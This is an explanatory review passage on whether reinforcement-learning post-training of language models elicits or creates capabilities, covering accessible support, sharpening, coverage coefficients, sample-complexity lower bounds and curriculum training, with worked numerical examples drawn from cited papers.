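Li and Liu combine several of these limits in "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice within finite budgets for sampling, decoding, search, optimization and divergence. They call training capability elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and capability creation if it changes the set. The training method alone does not determine which of these occurs. Supervised fine-tuning can pass on a stronger model's solutions, and reinforcement learning may only reinforce what the base model already does.

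They distinguish four regimes. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already shows the desired behaviour under ordinary sampling, and the training data contain plenty of examples of it. They place much instruction following and control of format and style in this regime. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then achieve much the same result, though one may need less data or be more stable.

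Tail reweighting concerns behaviours that seldom appear in one attempt but do appear over many. A success rate of 10⁻³ is typical. Training can raise test scores sharply, and Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake this for a new capability. They ask for evidence that the base model produces the behaviour when given a larger sampling budget.

The regime they call barrier-crossing discovery covers solutions that require a series of unlikely or unstable intermediate steps, such as long chains of reasoning or tool use. Reaching these solutions requires a change in how the model generates its attempts. Search software can keep several partial solutions in progress, a checker can reward useful steps before the final answer, and tools can bring in outside information. In the serial number example, if a checker marks each digit separately and the model keeps the confirmed digits, it needs about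 400 guesses on average instead of 10⁴⁰.

In unsupported regimes, neither the demonstrations nor the model's own attempts contain the behaviour, so training has nothing to imitate or reinforce. Li and Liu describe the base model's probability of the behaviour as zero, but they also write that "unsupported" is relative to the current model, budget and training process. Only this relative reading fits a softmax model.

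The regimes do not cover a model that learns the serial number from one training sentence. This is not elicitation, because the model could not have reached the number before. It is also neither barrier-crossing discovery nor an unsupported regime as they describe them, because training involved no search or step-by-step reward and a demonstration was available. Their general definition handles the case better. Under it, the training has created something, because a response that was out of reach is now within reach.

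Li and Liu also hold that no optimizer can amplify behaviours that the model never generates and nobody evaluates. This seems too strong, because different behaviours depend on the same weights. Training a network on sums of three-digit numbers might well improve its four-digit sums, even if it never attempted one during training.

The main objection to accessible support is that its boundary moves with the compute budget. If a solution has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the base model has about a 1% chance of finding it in 100 attempts and is almost certain to find it in 100,000. The same training run therefore counts as creating a capability under the smaller budget but only eliciting it under the larger one. Cheaper computing could change that classification without any change to either model. Li and Liu accept that the regions depend on the base model, the decoding method, the evaluation signal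 and the compute budget, and they do not offer accessible support as "a new formal object with a unique estimator".

This dependence is tolerable if researchers state the budget first. Cryptographers define a cipher's security relative to an amount of computation, because anyone could guess the key by luck and faster computers make guessing easier. They don't treat the possibility of a lucky guess as evidence that an attacker already knows the key. Researchers can similarly report which solutions the base model reaches with 100, 10,000 and a million attempts, and let readers decide which budget matters to them.

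Including optimization in the budget is more troublesome. If the budget allows as much training as the run under study used, everything the run achieved counts as accessible from the start, so by definition the run cannot have created a capability. If it allows no training, elicitation means only what prompting, sampling and search can find. Between these extremes, a researcher could allow a brief fine-tuning run on a few examples and test whether a much longer run achieves more. The result would depend on how much training the budget allows, so the researcher has to fix that amount before the test too.

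### The network and the algorithm it has learned

Another way to give the selection claim content is to define it by what the model computes instead of by a sampling budget. Suppose a network has learned to work as a calculator. Its final softmax layer gives "duck" some probability as the answer to 2 + 2, but the algorithm it has learned is addition, which never produces that answer. The network can therefore output far more answers than its learned algorithm can compute.

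The same distinction applies to large language models. Suppose somebody brought back from the year 3000 a solution to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Today's models would give that text a positive probability, but that doesn't mean any of them could have reasoned their way to it. As the number of attempts grows, a base model's successes should at some point stop reflecting its reasoning and become accidental. On this view, pre-training builds the algorithm, and reinforcement learning makes small adjustments to it and picks out its best results. If a solution needs a computation that the algorithm cannot express, reinforcement learning should do no better than it would on a network with random weights.

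This claim is more substantial than the one about positive probabilities, and it explains why GPT-2 is a poor place to start. In the calculator example, the network performs the same calculation whether the next token turns out to be "4" or "duck", so it can print "duck" without malfunctioning. The calculation produces the probabilities, and the sampling software then draws a token at random. The network's calculations differ only afterwards, when it continues from a text containing "duck".

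A better test is whether the base model's probabilities reflect the problem. Researchers could compare the probability of a correct step with that of a similar incorrect one. Before training on the serial number, the base model gives the right digits about the same probability as any others, so a correct guess would be luck. If a model gives the correct next line of a proof a probability of 1% and plausible wrong lines far less, its probabilities reflect the proof to some extent, even though it usually writes something else. Researchers could also change the numbers in a problem and see whether the rare successes persist, as they should if an algorithm produced them.

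Such tests still leave the learned algorithm loosely defined. A large network may contain many overlapping procedures, and researchers have no agreed rule for when adjusting one of them makes it a new algorithm. If they found a mechanism in the trained model that they had not found in the base model, a defender of the selection claim could answer that the base model already contained a weaker form of it. To make the claim refutable, its defenders would need to say what they expect to find inside the base model before looking at the trained one.

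The base model's original algorithm also may not limit what training can produce. A reward for the final answer strengthens whatever computation produced a successful response, including computations that the base model rarely used. The altered network then generates the next responses, and training strengthens the successful ones. Over many rounds, these changes may compound until the model uses a very different algorithm and gives responses that the base model could output but was never likely to work out. A pass@k comparison cannot settle whether this has happened, because a base model may win at large k by making more varied attempts, even if the trained model has learned a computation that the base model lacked.

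## What sharpening and coverage theorems prove

A selection claim that includes a budget is a claim about the resources training needs, such as the number of attempts. Since late 2024, theorists have proved when such requirements are unavoidable. The proofs use a coverage coefficient, a number that grows as the base model's probability of good responses shrinks. Definitions of this coefficient differ, and on the same problem one can give 100 while another gives more than 10⁴⁵.

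### Sharpening toward the model's own preferences

Language models sometimes improve after training on their own responses, even when nobody has graded them. This is puzzling because self-training cannot create information that the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that self-training makes the model's existing knowledge easier to reach. A model can quickly compute the probability of any response it is given, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so probably no efficient method always works. A model may therefore be better at scoring responses than at producing the ones it scores highest.

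Suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 0.06. After B, it produces one particular continuation 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses A and misses the most probable response.

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as moving a model toward responses with a high self-reward, which is a score computed from the model alone. Their theorems use the log probability of the whole response:

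r_self(y | x) = log p₀(y | x).

Let y*(x) be the most probable response to prompt x under the starting model p₀. A trained model π is (ε, δ)-sharpened if π(y*(x) | x) is at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the trained model gives the starting model's most probable response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. The definition does not require that response to be correct. In practice δ only has to be below ½, because greedy decoding always finds a response whose probability exceeds ½.

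The theory allows the starting model p₀ to have had some post-training already, so it doesn't have to be a base model in the sense used so far. Most of the models in the experiments started with some post-training.

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of sharpening a model. The first, SFT-Sharpening, begins with best-of-N sampling, which keeps the most probable of N responses the model generates for each prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on these responses so that it learns to produce such responses in one attempt.

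The second, RLHF-Sharpening, is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and the self-reward in place of an outside reward. Putting log p₀ into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(log p₀(y | x)/β) = p₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 0.1 the exponent is 11, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 2,048 times as probable, but one that was 1% more probable becomes only 12% more probable. The guarantee for this method therefore assumes a gap in probability between the two most probable responses. Best-of-N doesn't need this gap, because it keeps the more probable response whenever both appear in the same batch.

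### How many samples sharpening needs

The coverage coefficient of Huang and colleagues is

C_cov = average over prompts of 1/p₀(y*(x) | x).

C_cov is the expected number of attempts the model needs to write its favourite response, averaged over prompts. If the favourite has a probability of 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C_cov is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505. Prompts where the favourite is rare therefore dominate the average.

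To prove a lower bound, Huang and colleagues limit what an algorithm can do. It can draw prompts, sample responses from p₀ and see the probability of each response it sampled. Let m be the total number of responses, and let Π be a set of models that the algorithm has to be able to sharpen. For some sets Π, every algorithm of this kind needs

m ≳ C log|Π| / [ε² (1 + log(C/ε))],

where C limits the coverage coefficient of the models in Π and the sign ≳ hides a constant factor. SFT-Sharpening comes close to this bound. It uses about C_cov/ε responses per prompt, or roughly 10,000 in the example if ε = 0.05, before constants and a factor that depends on δ. A version that keeps sampling for longer on harder prompts reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

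The bound holds for some sets of models, but others can be far easier to sharpen. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the log probability of a response depends linearly on d known features of it, apart from a normalizing term. The favourite response can then have a probability exponentially small in d, so SFT-Sharpening needs exponentially many samples. XPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that deliberately tries unfamiliar responses, needs only polynomially many. Every response it tries gives information about the weights on the features, which also determine the probabilities of responses it has never seen. Best-of-N makes no use of the other responses once the favourite appears.

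Huang and colleagues describe this example as stylized, because anyone who knew the feature weights could rescale them. But it proves that a tiny starting probability does not by itself make sharpening inefficient.

The coefficient is also very large for long responses, because it depends on the probability of one exact wording. If the favourite response has 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, C_cov is about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results in which the model may sharpen toward any response nearly as probable as the favourite. This can greatly reduce the coefficient.

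### What the sharpening experiments found

Huang and colleagues first tested best-of-N sampling without any training. They gave seven models tasks in mathematics, logic and college-level science, usually using 256 questions from each set, and kept the most probable of up to 50 responses. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, although every model improved on at least one task and at least one model improved on every task. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 responses.

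They then tried SFT-Sharpening on four combinations where best-of-50 had looked promising. The table compares the fine-tuned model's accuracy when sampled once per question with the starting model's accuracy under greedy decoding.

| Model | Task | Lift in accuracy over greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (true-or-false logic questions) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
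| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8k (school mathematics problems) | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

These figures are averages over three runs and use the best checkpoint from training, which probably makes the results look better than they are. Mistral-7B got worse at first and spent about 90% of its training recovering.

Some models also performed worse with best-of-N as N increased. Llama-3.2-3B performed so poorly that its probabilities were a bad guide to correctness. On GSM8k, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct increasingly selected short responses that left out the reasoning, because every extra token lowers the probability of a response. Dividing the log probability by the length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally worked better.

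Huang and colleagues also found that the 50 responses nearly always included at least one correct answer. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge on true-or-false or four-option questions, because 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. It is stronger evidence on mathematics problems, where lucky guesses are much rarer.

### When the preferred answer is wrong

Because sharpening uses no outside verifier, it helps only where the model's preferred response is right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives one wrong answer 50% of the time. Training it to agree with its most common answer will make it give that wrong answer almost every time. An outside verifier would instead reward the correct answer and push the model toward it.

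The choice of self-reward can determine which answer sharpening favours. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, in a hundred different wordings with a probability of 0.4% each, and a wrong answer 2% of the time, always in the same stock phrase. The stock phrase is the most probable single response, so sharpening toward it favours the wrong answer, while a majority vote over final answers favours the right one.

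A model's preferred answer is often wrong on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 questions and on 73.33% of questions in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. It also describes a training run in which the model learned to produce answers that agreed with each other more often, so the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

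Interactions between problems can make this worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that existing theory treats each problem separately and predicts that the model will move toward its initial majority answer. When a model trains on many problems at once, a self-reinforcing change on one problem can spread to others, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that training succeeds early and then collapses, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse.

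Even a small amount of outside information can help. *Checking the Checkers* collects results in which training on majority answers that had passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, gave an average score of 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the true answers. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

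An improvement is also weak evidence that a reward contained useful information. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* finds that even random rewards can improve performance on a narrow set of prompts if the model already gives the correct answers a high probability. Random rewards over a broad set of prompts make the model's responses more random and reduce its capabilities.

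### The looser use of "sharpening"

Many researchers use "sharpening" for almost any gain from reinforcement learning, including gains from an outside checker. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the word for training that raises success on a single attempt but often reduces the range of problems the model can solve over many attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) uses "distribution sharpening" for amplifying a few rewarded behaviours that the base model already has.

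*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) keeps closer to the technical meaning. It formalizes the hypothesis that post-training concentrates the base model's distribution around its most probable responses, and contrasts this with learning from a task reward. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples from a sharpened base model, without training it, to test whether the trained model's distribution is simply a sharper version of the base model's.

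The two meanings lead to different predictions. Sharpening in the technical sense never changes which of two responses is more probable. Suppose a base model gives a wrong response a probability of 0.3 and a right one 0.01. Raising both to the power 11 makes the wrong response about 2 × 10¹⁶ times as probable as the right one. Using a checker with the same β of 0.1 instead multiplies the odds in favour of the right response by about 22,000, which makes it 734 times as probable as the wrong one.

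The claim that training only sharpens, in this sense, is therefore easy to test. Researchers can look for responses that were less probable than some wrong response before training and more probable than that same response afterwards. Finding many would refute this claim but not the broader one that training selects among responses the base model could already produce.

### The cost of finding rewarded responses

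Foster and colleagues study training with an outside reward. They count the responses that the algorithm samples separately from those for which it requests a reward. Rewards can be harder to obtain than samples, for instance if a person has to mark each response.

Their coverage coefficient is the largest density ratio between the optimal model and the base model:

C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y | x)/p₀(y | x).

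Here π* is the optimum of reward minus β times the KL divergence. For a single problem with a checker that returns 1 or 0, the formula for π* gives

C_cov = e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)),

where p is the base model's success rate. This always lies between half of the smaller of 1/p and e^(1/β), and that smaller number itself. With a weak penalty, C_cov is therefore about 1/p, the expected number of attempts before the first success.

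This definition covers all correct responses together. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, in countless different wordings, and its most likely response has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶. Foster and colleagues' coefficient, which measures how hard it is to find any correct response, is then at most 100. Huang and colleagues' coefficient is 10⁴⁶ because it measures how hard it is to find one exact text.

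Foster and colleagues summarize their lower bound on the number of sampled responses as

T_comp ≳ min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)},

where R_max is the largest possible reward. They prove it for models that reweight the base model using d features of each response. This is similar to training only the last layer of a network. The algorithm learns about these features only from the responses it samples. In the hardest case, one hidden response earns a high reward and the base model rarely writes it. The algorithm can sample from the base model until the response appears, or search blindly through the possible feature weights, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d. It can avoid both only by requesting rewards for a substantial share of all possible responses, at least one in eight.

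The formal theorem is somewhat weaker than the summary. With R_max = 1 and at least 1/β³ features, it guarantees only the smaller of C_cov and e^(1/(2β)), up to a constant factor. The difference matters for the 20-step task that the base model completes about once in a million attempts (p = 2⁻²⁰).

| β | Success rate at the optimum | C_cov | exp(1/β) | Bound from the formal theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
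| 0.1 | 2.1% | 21,600 | 22,000 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 1.05 million | 485 million | 22,000 |
| 0.025 | Almost 100% | 1.05 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.05 million |

At β = 0.1 the penalty is so strong that even the optimal model usually fails. At β = 0.05 the optimal model almost always succeeds, but the theorem guarantees only that about 22,000 samples are needed. The bound reaches the full million only when the penalty is weaker still. All these bounds apply to the hardest problem with the given β and C_cov, which may not be this 20-step task.

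### Rewards can be cheap when samples are not

Foster and colleagues prove that the number of rewards can stay small even if the number of samples is huge. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the base model but requests rewards only when the features of a pair differ in a direction it has not yet explored. The features can differ in only d independent directions, so the number of rewards it needs is polynomial in d, however many responses it draws. It then uses those rewards to predict the reward of other responses.

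Common methods do not have this advantage. Online DPO, a version of direct preference optimization, keeps sampling new responses from the current model during training and requests rewards for them. In the worst case, it needs about min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} samples and as many rewards. XPO's exploration reduces the number of rewards to a polynomial, but Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that it cannot also run in polynomial time in general. The same holds for any algorithm that requests rewards only for responses sampled from models in the class it is training.

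SpannerSampling avoids this limit by sampling from the base model and rejecting most of the samples. The policy it returns works the same way, so producing one answer can take on the order of C_cov samples. On the 20-step task with a weak penalty, that would be about a million attempts per answer, and a user would hardly say that such a model had learned to solve the task.

### Replacing whole responses with steps

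An algorithm can need far less computation if it explores step by step. Foster and colleagues define a second coefficient, C_cond, as the largest density ratio for any single step given the steps before it. In the 20-step task, training can at most raise the probability of a correct step from ½ to 1, so C_cond for these steps is at most 2, while C_cov is about a million. With 40 steps, C_cond would still be at most 2, but C_cov could reach a trillion.

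The number of samples their multi-turn algorithm needs is polynomial in C_cond, the number of steps, the number of features and the required accuracy, and does not depend on C_cov. The algorithm can return to a partial response and try different continuations. It works backward from the last step and estimates how promising each partial response is, so it can choose good early steps before it has found a completely successful response. A step can be a single token or something larger, such as a lemma in a proof.

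This requires the additional assumption that the optimal model itself chooses each step with a softmax over known features of the text so far, using the right feature weights. Foster and colleagues point out that a reward linear in these features does not guarantee this. They also regard the theorem as a proof of concept, because its polynomial is much worse than the one for SpannerSampling.

The assumption rules out problems like guessing a hidden code. Suppose the correct response is a random string of 20 bits, the base model chooses each bit at random, and the checker accepts only the complete string. Each step again needs a density ratio of only 2, but a rejection doesn't show which bits were right. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that algorithms that receive only final rewards need a number of reward evaluations proportional to the coverage coefficient for whole responses.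 The proof uses random bit strings to show that, on some instances with a coefficient of C, an algorithm limited to C/40 evaluations has at most a one-in-four chance of any success. For C = 2²⁰, C/40 is about 26,000 evaluations.

The two theorems are compatible because describing every possible hidden code would require an enormous number of features. With only a few features, partial solutions must resemble each other in ways that help predict their value. The multi-turn algorithm is efficient because of this structure, which a small density ratio at each step does not provide. Training in stages also depends on such information about partial solutions.

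### Why pre-training loss does not measure coverage

If coverage determines the resources post-training needs, developers want pre-training to produce good coverage. They usually monitor the cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a lower loss may not make a model a better starting point for post-training.

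They define a coverage profile instead of a single coefficient. Draw a response y from the distribution that produced the training data, p_data, and compare its probability there with its probability under the model p₀. The profile is

Cov_N = probability that p_data(y | x)/p₀(y | x) ≥ N.

The coverage profile at N is the share of the data to which the model assigns a probability at least N times lower than the data distribution does, so a lower value is better. The loss reflects the average logarithm of the ratio of the data probability to the model probability, which is the KL divergence of the data from the model.

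Suppose model A makes every response in the data e times too rare. Its KL divergence is 1 nat, but its Cov₁₀₀ is zero because no response is 100 times too rare. Model B gives 95% of the data the right probability and makes the remaining 5% about 22,000 times too rare. Its divergence is 0.5 nats, so its loss is lower, but its Cov₁₀₀ is 5%. If the solutions to hard problems are in that 5%, model A is the better starting point.

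Chen and colleagues prove a general link between the two measures:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

For model A and N = 100, the bound allows up to 28% of the data to be badly covered, although the true share is zero. The bound becomes useless for long responses because KL divergence adds up over the tokens. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token becomes 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound would then require about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷, attempts to guarantee that at most 10% of the data is badly covered.

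Models usually do much better than this. In a graph reasoning experiment, the KL divergence grew in proportion to problem length, but the coverage profile hardly changed. During training, the divergence fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the divergence did.

Their main theorem explains why coverage can improve faster than the loss. Suppose one response makes up 0.1% of the data and a model trains on 500 examples. The response has a 39% chance of appearing at least once. If it doesn't, a model that simply matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though only 0.1% of the data is uncovered. A softmax model would have a finite divergence, though rare omissions could still dominate it. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on Cov_N that shrinks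 with more training data and doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the response.

They also suggest choosing between checkpoints by comparing them in pairs. In each comparison, a checkpoint's deficit is the number of held-out responses to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. The best checkpoint is the one whose largest deficit is smallest. In the graph experiment, this method picked better starting points for pass@N than choosing the lowest KL divergence. It doesn't require p_data, which developers cannot compute for ordinary text.

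Good coverage of the training data helps only if the data contain good solutions. Chen and colleagues assume that good solutions appear in the data with some minimum frequency. They prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. They make no such claim for reinforcement learning, and say the minimal conditions for it to work are unclear.

### Selection as a claim about cost

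These results suggest a falsifiable version of the selection claim. In this version, if a base model solves a problem with probability p, training with a final-answer checker takes about 1/p attempts at that problem before the model solves it reliably. On the 20-step task, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of including at least one success. If models regularly learned such tasks from 10,000 attempts at each, this version of the claim would be false.

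The claim is most plausible where successes are already common. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown success rates. It uses a softmax to favour machines that have paid out more often, and makes no special effort to explore. If there are 1,000 machines with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten pay out more than 99% of the time. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as possible by reweighting what has worked. With only a few machines, the same method can settle on a bad one and keep losing. Overman and Bayati call the link to language models a structural analogy, since their theorem does not cover the algorithms used to train those models.

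If fine-tuning took little computation to improve a model on problems it rarely solves, that would refute the claim that such gains require a lot of computation. It would not contradict the theorems, because their lower bounds concern the hardest cases and algorithms that learn about the model only through sampling. Developers can also use the network's weights, demonstrations, rewards for partial progress and other problems. Foster and colleagues' lower bound uses a single prompt, so the model cannot practise on easier problems first.

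## How training in stages makes long solutions likely

Practice on easier problems or rewards for partial progress can make it feasible to learn a long solution. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the base model has a one in ten chance of getting each step right if the earlier steps are right. It then writes the whole solution with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If a checker scores only finished solutions, the first success takes about 10¹⁰ samples.

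Now suppose the checker can also score partial solutions. In the first stage, it rewards every response whose first step is right, even if later steps are wrong. About one sample in ten earns the reward, and training makes the model take that step reliably. In the next stage, the checker rewards responses whose first two steps are right. The model already gets the first one right, so about one sample in ten succeeds again. Ten such stages take about 100 samples.

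| Stages completed | Samples so far | Probability of the whole solution | Density ratio against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁰ |

This is staged amplification, which raises the probability of a long solution in steps that each need only a modest density ratio. The final ratio is 10¹⁰, the same as after a successful direct search, but here it is the product of ten ratios of 10. The total number of samples needed is only the sum of those drawn at each step.

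The example assumes that one success per stage is enough and that training then makes the step certain. If each stage needed 1,000 successes, the total would be 100,000 samples, compared with 10¹³ for direct search. If training made each step only 90% reliable, getting one success at each of the ten stages would take about 170 samples in total, and the final model would succeed 35% of the time. Later stages would probably improve these figures, because they keep rewarding the early steps.

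The checker supplies far more information when training proceeds in stages. A mark that comes out positive one time in ten carries 0.47 bits on average, whereas a mark on the whole solution carries about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ bits at the start of training. Picking out one solution in 10¹⁰ takes about 33 bits, and 100 of the one-in-ten marks can carry up to 47 bits.

A KL penalty can stop staged training partway. With a maximum reward of 1, β = 0.1 and a penalty that is always measured from the base model, the optimal model completes the first four steps 69% of the time but the first five only 18%. If the penalty is instead measured from the model at the start of each stage, training can continue, because no stage has to raise a probability by more than a factor of 10.

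### Why a group of failures produces no update

Many developers train on verifiable rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of N responses to the same problem, and the method computes an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation + a small constant).

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If one response in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that the group then provides no learning signal. The same happens when all eight succeed.

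Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 changes nothing here, because subtracting the average score cancels the difference. A simpler method without the subtraction would make the eight failed responses less likely, but with billions of other wrong responses possible, the right one would hardly become more likely.

For a success rate μ, a group contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − μᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

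At every stage of the example, N = 8 and μ = 0.1, so this is 57%. With the same N and μ = 10⁻¹⁰, it is about one group in 1.25 billion.

The gradient can also be tiny even when it is calculated exactly from every possible response, without sampling. The success rate p is the sum of π(y) over all correct responses y, and the gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). The gradient of p is therefore p times the average gradient of log π(y) over correct responses, weighted by π(y). If this average has a moderate size, the gradient of p is on the order of 10⁻¹⁰.

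### When stages save an exponential amount of sampling

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, turn this idea into a general condition. A curriculum is a series of training tasks that usually runs from easy to hard. Let N be the number of samples that direct training needs, and suppose a curriculum of L stages leads to the same model. If each stage needs only about C = N^(1/L) samples, the curriculum saves a factor of

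N / (L × C) = Cᴸ / (L × C).

In the ten-step example, C and L are both 10, so the factor is 10⁸. Some stages can be harder than others. If a stage takes Cᵖ attempts, the reduction is still exponential as long as p is much smaller than L.

The condition assumes that suitable stages exist, so Bu and colleagues describe a class of tasks that has them. The model receives d items. At each step it selects one of roughly d permitted items and combines it with its running result, using a fixed operation. The possible selections form a tree, and the base model chooses among the branches at random. A particular solution with ℓ steps therefore has probability of order d^−(ℓ+1), with a factor of roughly 1/d for each selection and another for choosing to stop at the right point. Reaching that solution directly from the base model requires a density ratio of about d^(ℓ+1), but going from one stage to the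 next requires only about d.

One task in this class is parity. The input is d bits, and the model has to say whether an unknown set of k positions contains an odd number of ones. It can do this by going through those positions one at a time and updating its answer. Checking only the final bit gives little guidance, because a model that used a wrong position still gets the right bit half the time. Choosing the first position correctly raises the success rate only slightly above ½, and detecting a difference of size g takes about 1/g² samples.

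Because of this squaring, direct training needs even more samples than the rarity of the solution suggests. Bu and colleagues prove that direct training needs at least about d^(2k+2) samples, while a curriculum needs at most about (k + 1)d². With d = 8 and k = 3, that is 16.8 million samples for direct training and 256 for the curriculum, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem covers two curricula. A depth-increasing curriculum cuts responses off after a few steps, rewards the right intermediate result and then allows more steps. A hint-decreasing curriculum gives the model a nearly complete correct solution to finish, then shortens the hint one step at a time. Increasing the depth requires a checker that can recognize correct intermediate results, while hints require an existing correct solution. If the first hint in the ten-step example contained nine steps, it would supply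 about 30 of the 33 bits. Success with hints is therefore weak evidence that a checker's marks alone would have been enough.

In simulations of parity with d = 8 and k = 3, training converged with 76 samples under either curriculum, compared with 1,600,076 for direct training. When Bu and colleagues searched for the right positions without training the model, a curriculum reduced the number of reward checks from 251,410 to 1,410. They also examined the trained models' attention, which selects the position to use next. After training with either curriculum, attention followed the correct sequence closely, while direct training left substantial weight on wrong links.

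The contrast is partly due to the different training methods. The lower bound for direct training applies to one large gradient update, whereas the curricula get k + 1 updates. Bu and colleagues note that algorithms that compare examples with each other can do better, for instance by treating parity as a system of linear equations. They also assume that the base model can already perform the basic operations, and train only the part that chooses positions.

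The benefit was much smaller on ordinary reasoning tasks. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on MATH, Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) and Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks). Average accuracy with a single attempt was 0.3% before training, 4.7% after ordinary GRPO, 6.4% with increasing depth and 5.7% with decreasing hints. On MATH, accuracy was lower with decreasing hints (4.3%) than with ordinary GRPO (7.0%). The base model could already solve many of these problems within a few hundred attempts, so there was no reason to expect an exponential benefit.

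### Letting the model's own results choose the stages

Someone had to design these curricula, whereas in an autocurriculum the model's own successes and failures determine what it practises next. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds an autocurriculum from boosting, an older technique for combining mediocre predictors into an accurate one. Each round trains a new model, mostly on problems that the earlier models tend to get wrong, and the models then vote on the answer.

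Suppose the base model has at least a 1/C probability of writing the correct chain of reasoning for any given problem, and training should reach an error rate of ε. For a fixed class of models, and ignoring logarithmic factors, ordinary training needs about C/ε sampled responses. The autocurriculum needs about C + 1/ε, because it has to search for correct chains on only a small selection of the problems. With C = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the number of responses falls from about 100,000 to about 1,100.

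But with C = 10¹⁰, it falls only from 10¹² to 10¹⁰. Choosing among full-length problems cannot remove the work needed to find the first correct solution.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce that requirement for tasks that break into shorter problems of the same sort. Each task applies one unknown rule repeatedly to a running state, as in adding up a long list of numbers modulo 7. Any block of consecutive steps is itself a valid short problem that starts from the state at the beginning of the block.

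Suppose a calculation has 100 steps and the base model gets the result of any ten-step block right one time in ten. The probability that it gets all ten blocks right in one attempt is 10⁻¹⁰. The algorithm instead guesses the first block's result until the checker confirms one, then starts the second block from there. It needs about 100 guesses to get the results of all ten blocks. It uses these results to train a model on single blocks, then runs that model ten times in a row.

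Errors add up when the block model is run repeatedly. Keeping the error of the whole calculation below 25% requires an average error of at most 2.5% on each of the ten blocks, so the algorithm first uses boosting to make the block model more accurate. The total computation then depends on how often the base model solves a block, not on how often it solves the full problem. Rajaraman and colleagues call this "coverage expansion".

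The method needs a checker for every block, and the running state must contain everything that later steps depend on. A mathematical proof fits the second requirement less well, since its last line may use any earlier one. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption about the state excludes transformers that attend to their whole history, though one "state" can stand for a block of tokens. They also note that no algorithm can avoid the exponential amount of work on problems without such structure, citing the lower bound by Foster and colleagues.

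### Why some of the problems have to be short

Rewards for partial progress are unnecessary if the training set includes enough short problems. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove this for a path-following task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and names a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point, and may write down other points before answering. The reward depends only on the final answer. The short problems start near the end of a chain, so they need few steps.

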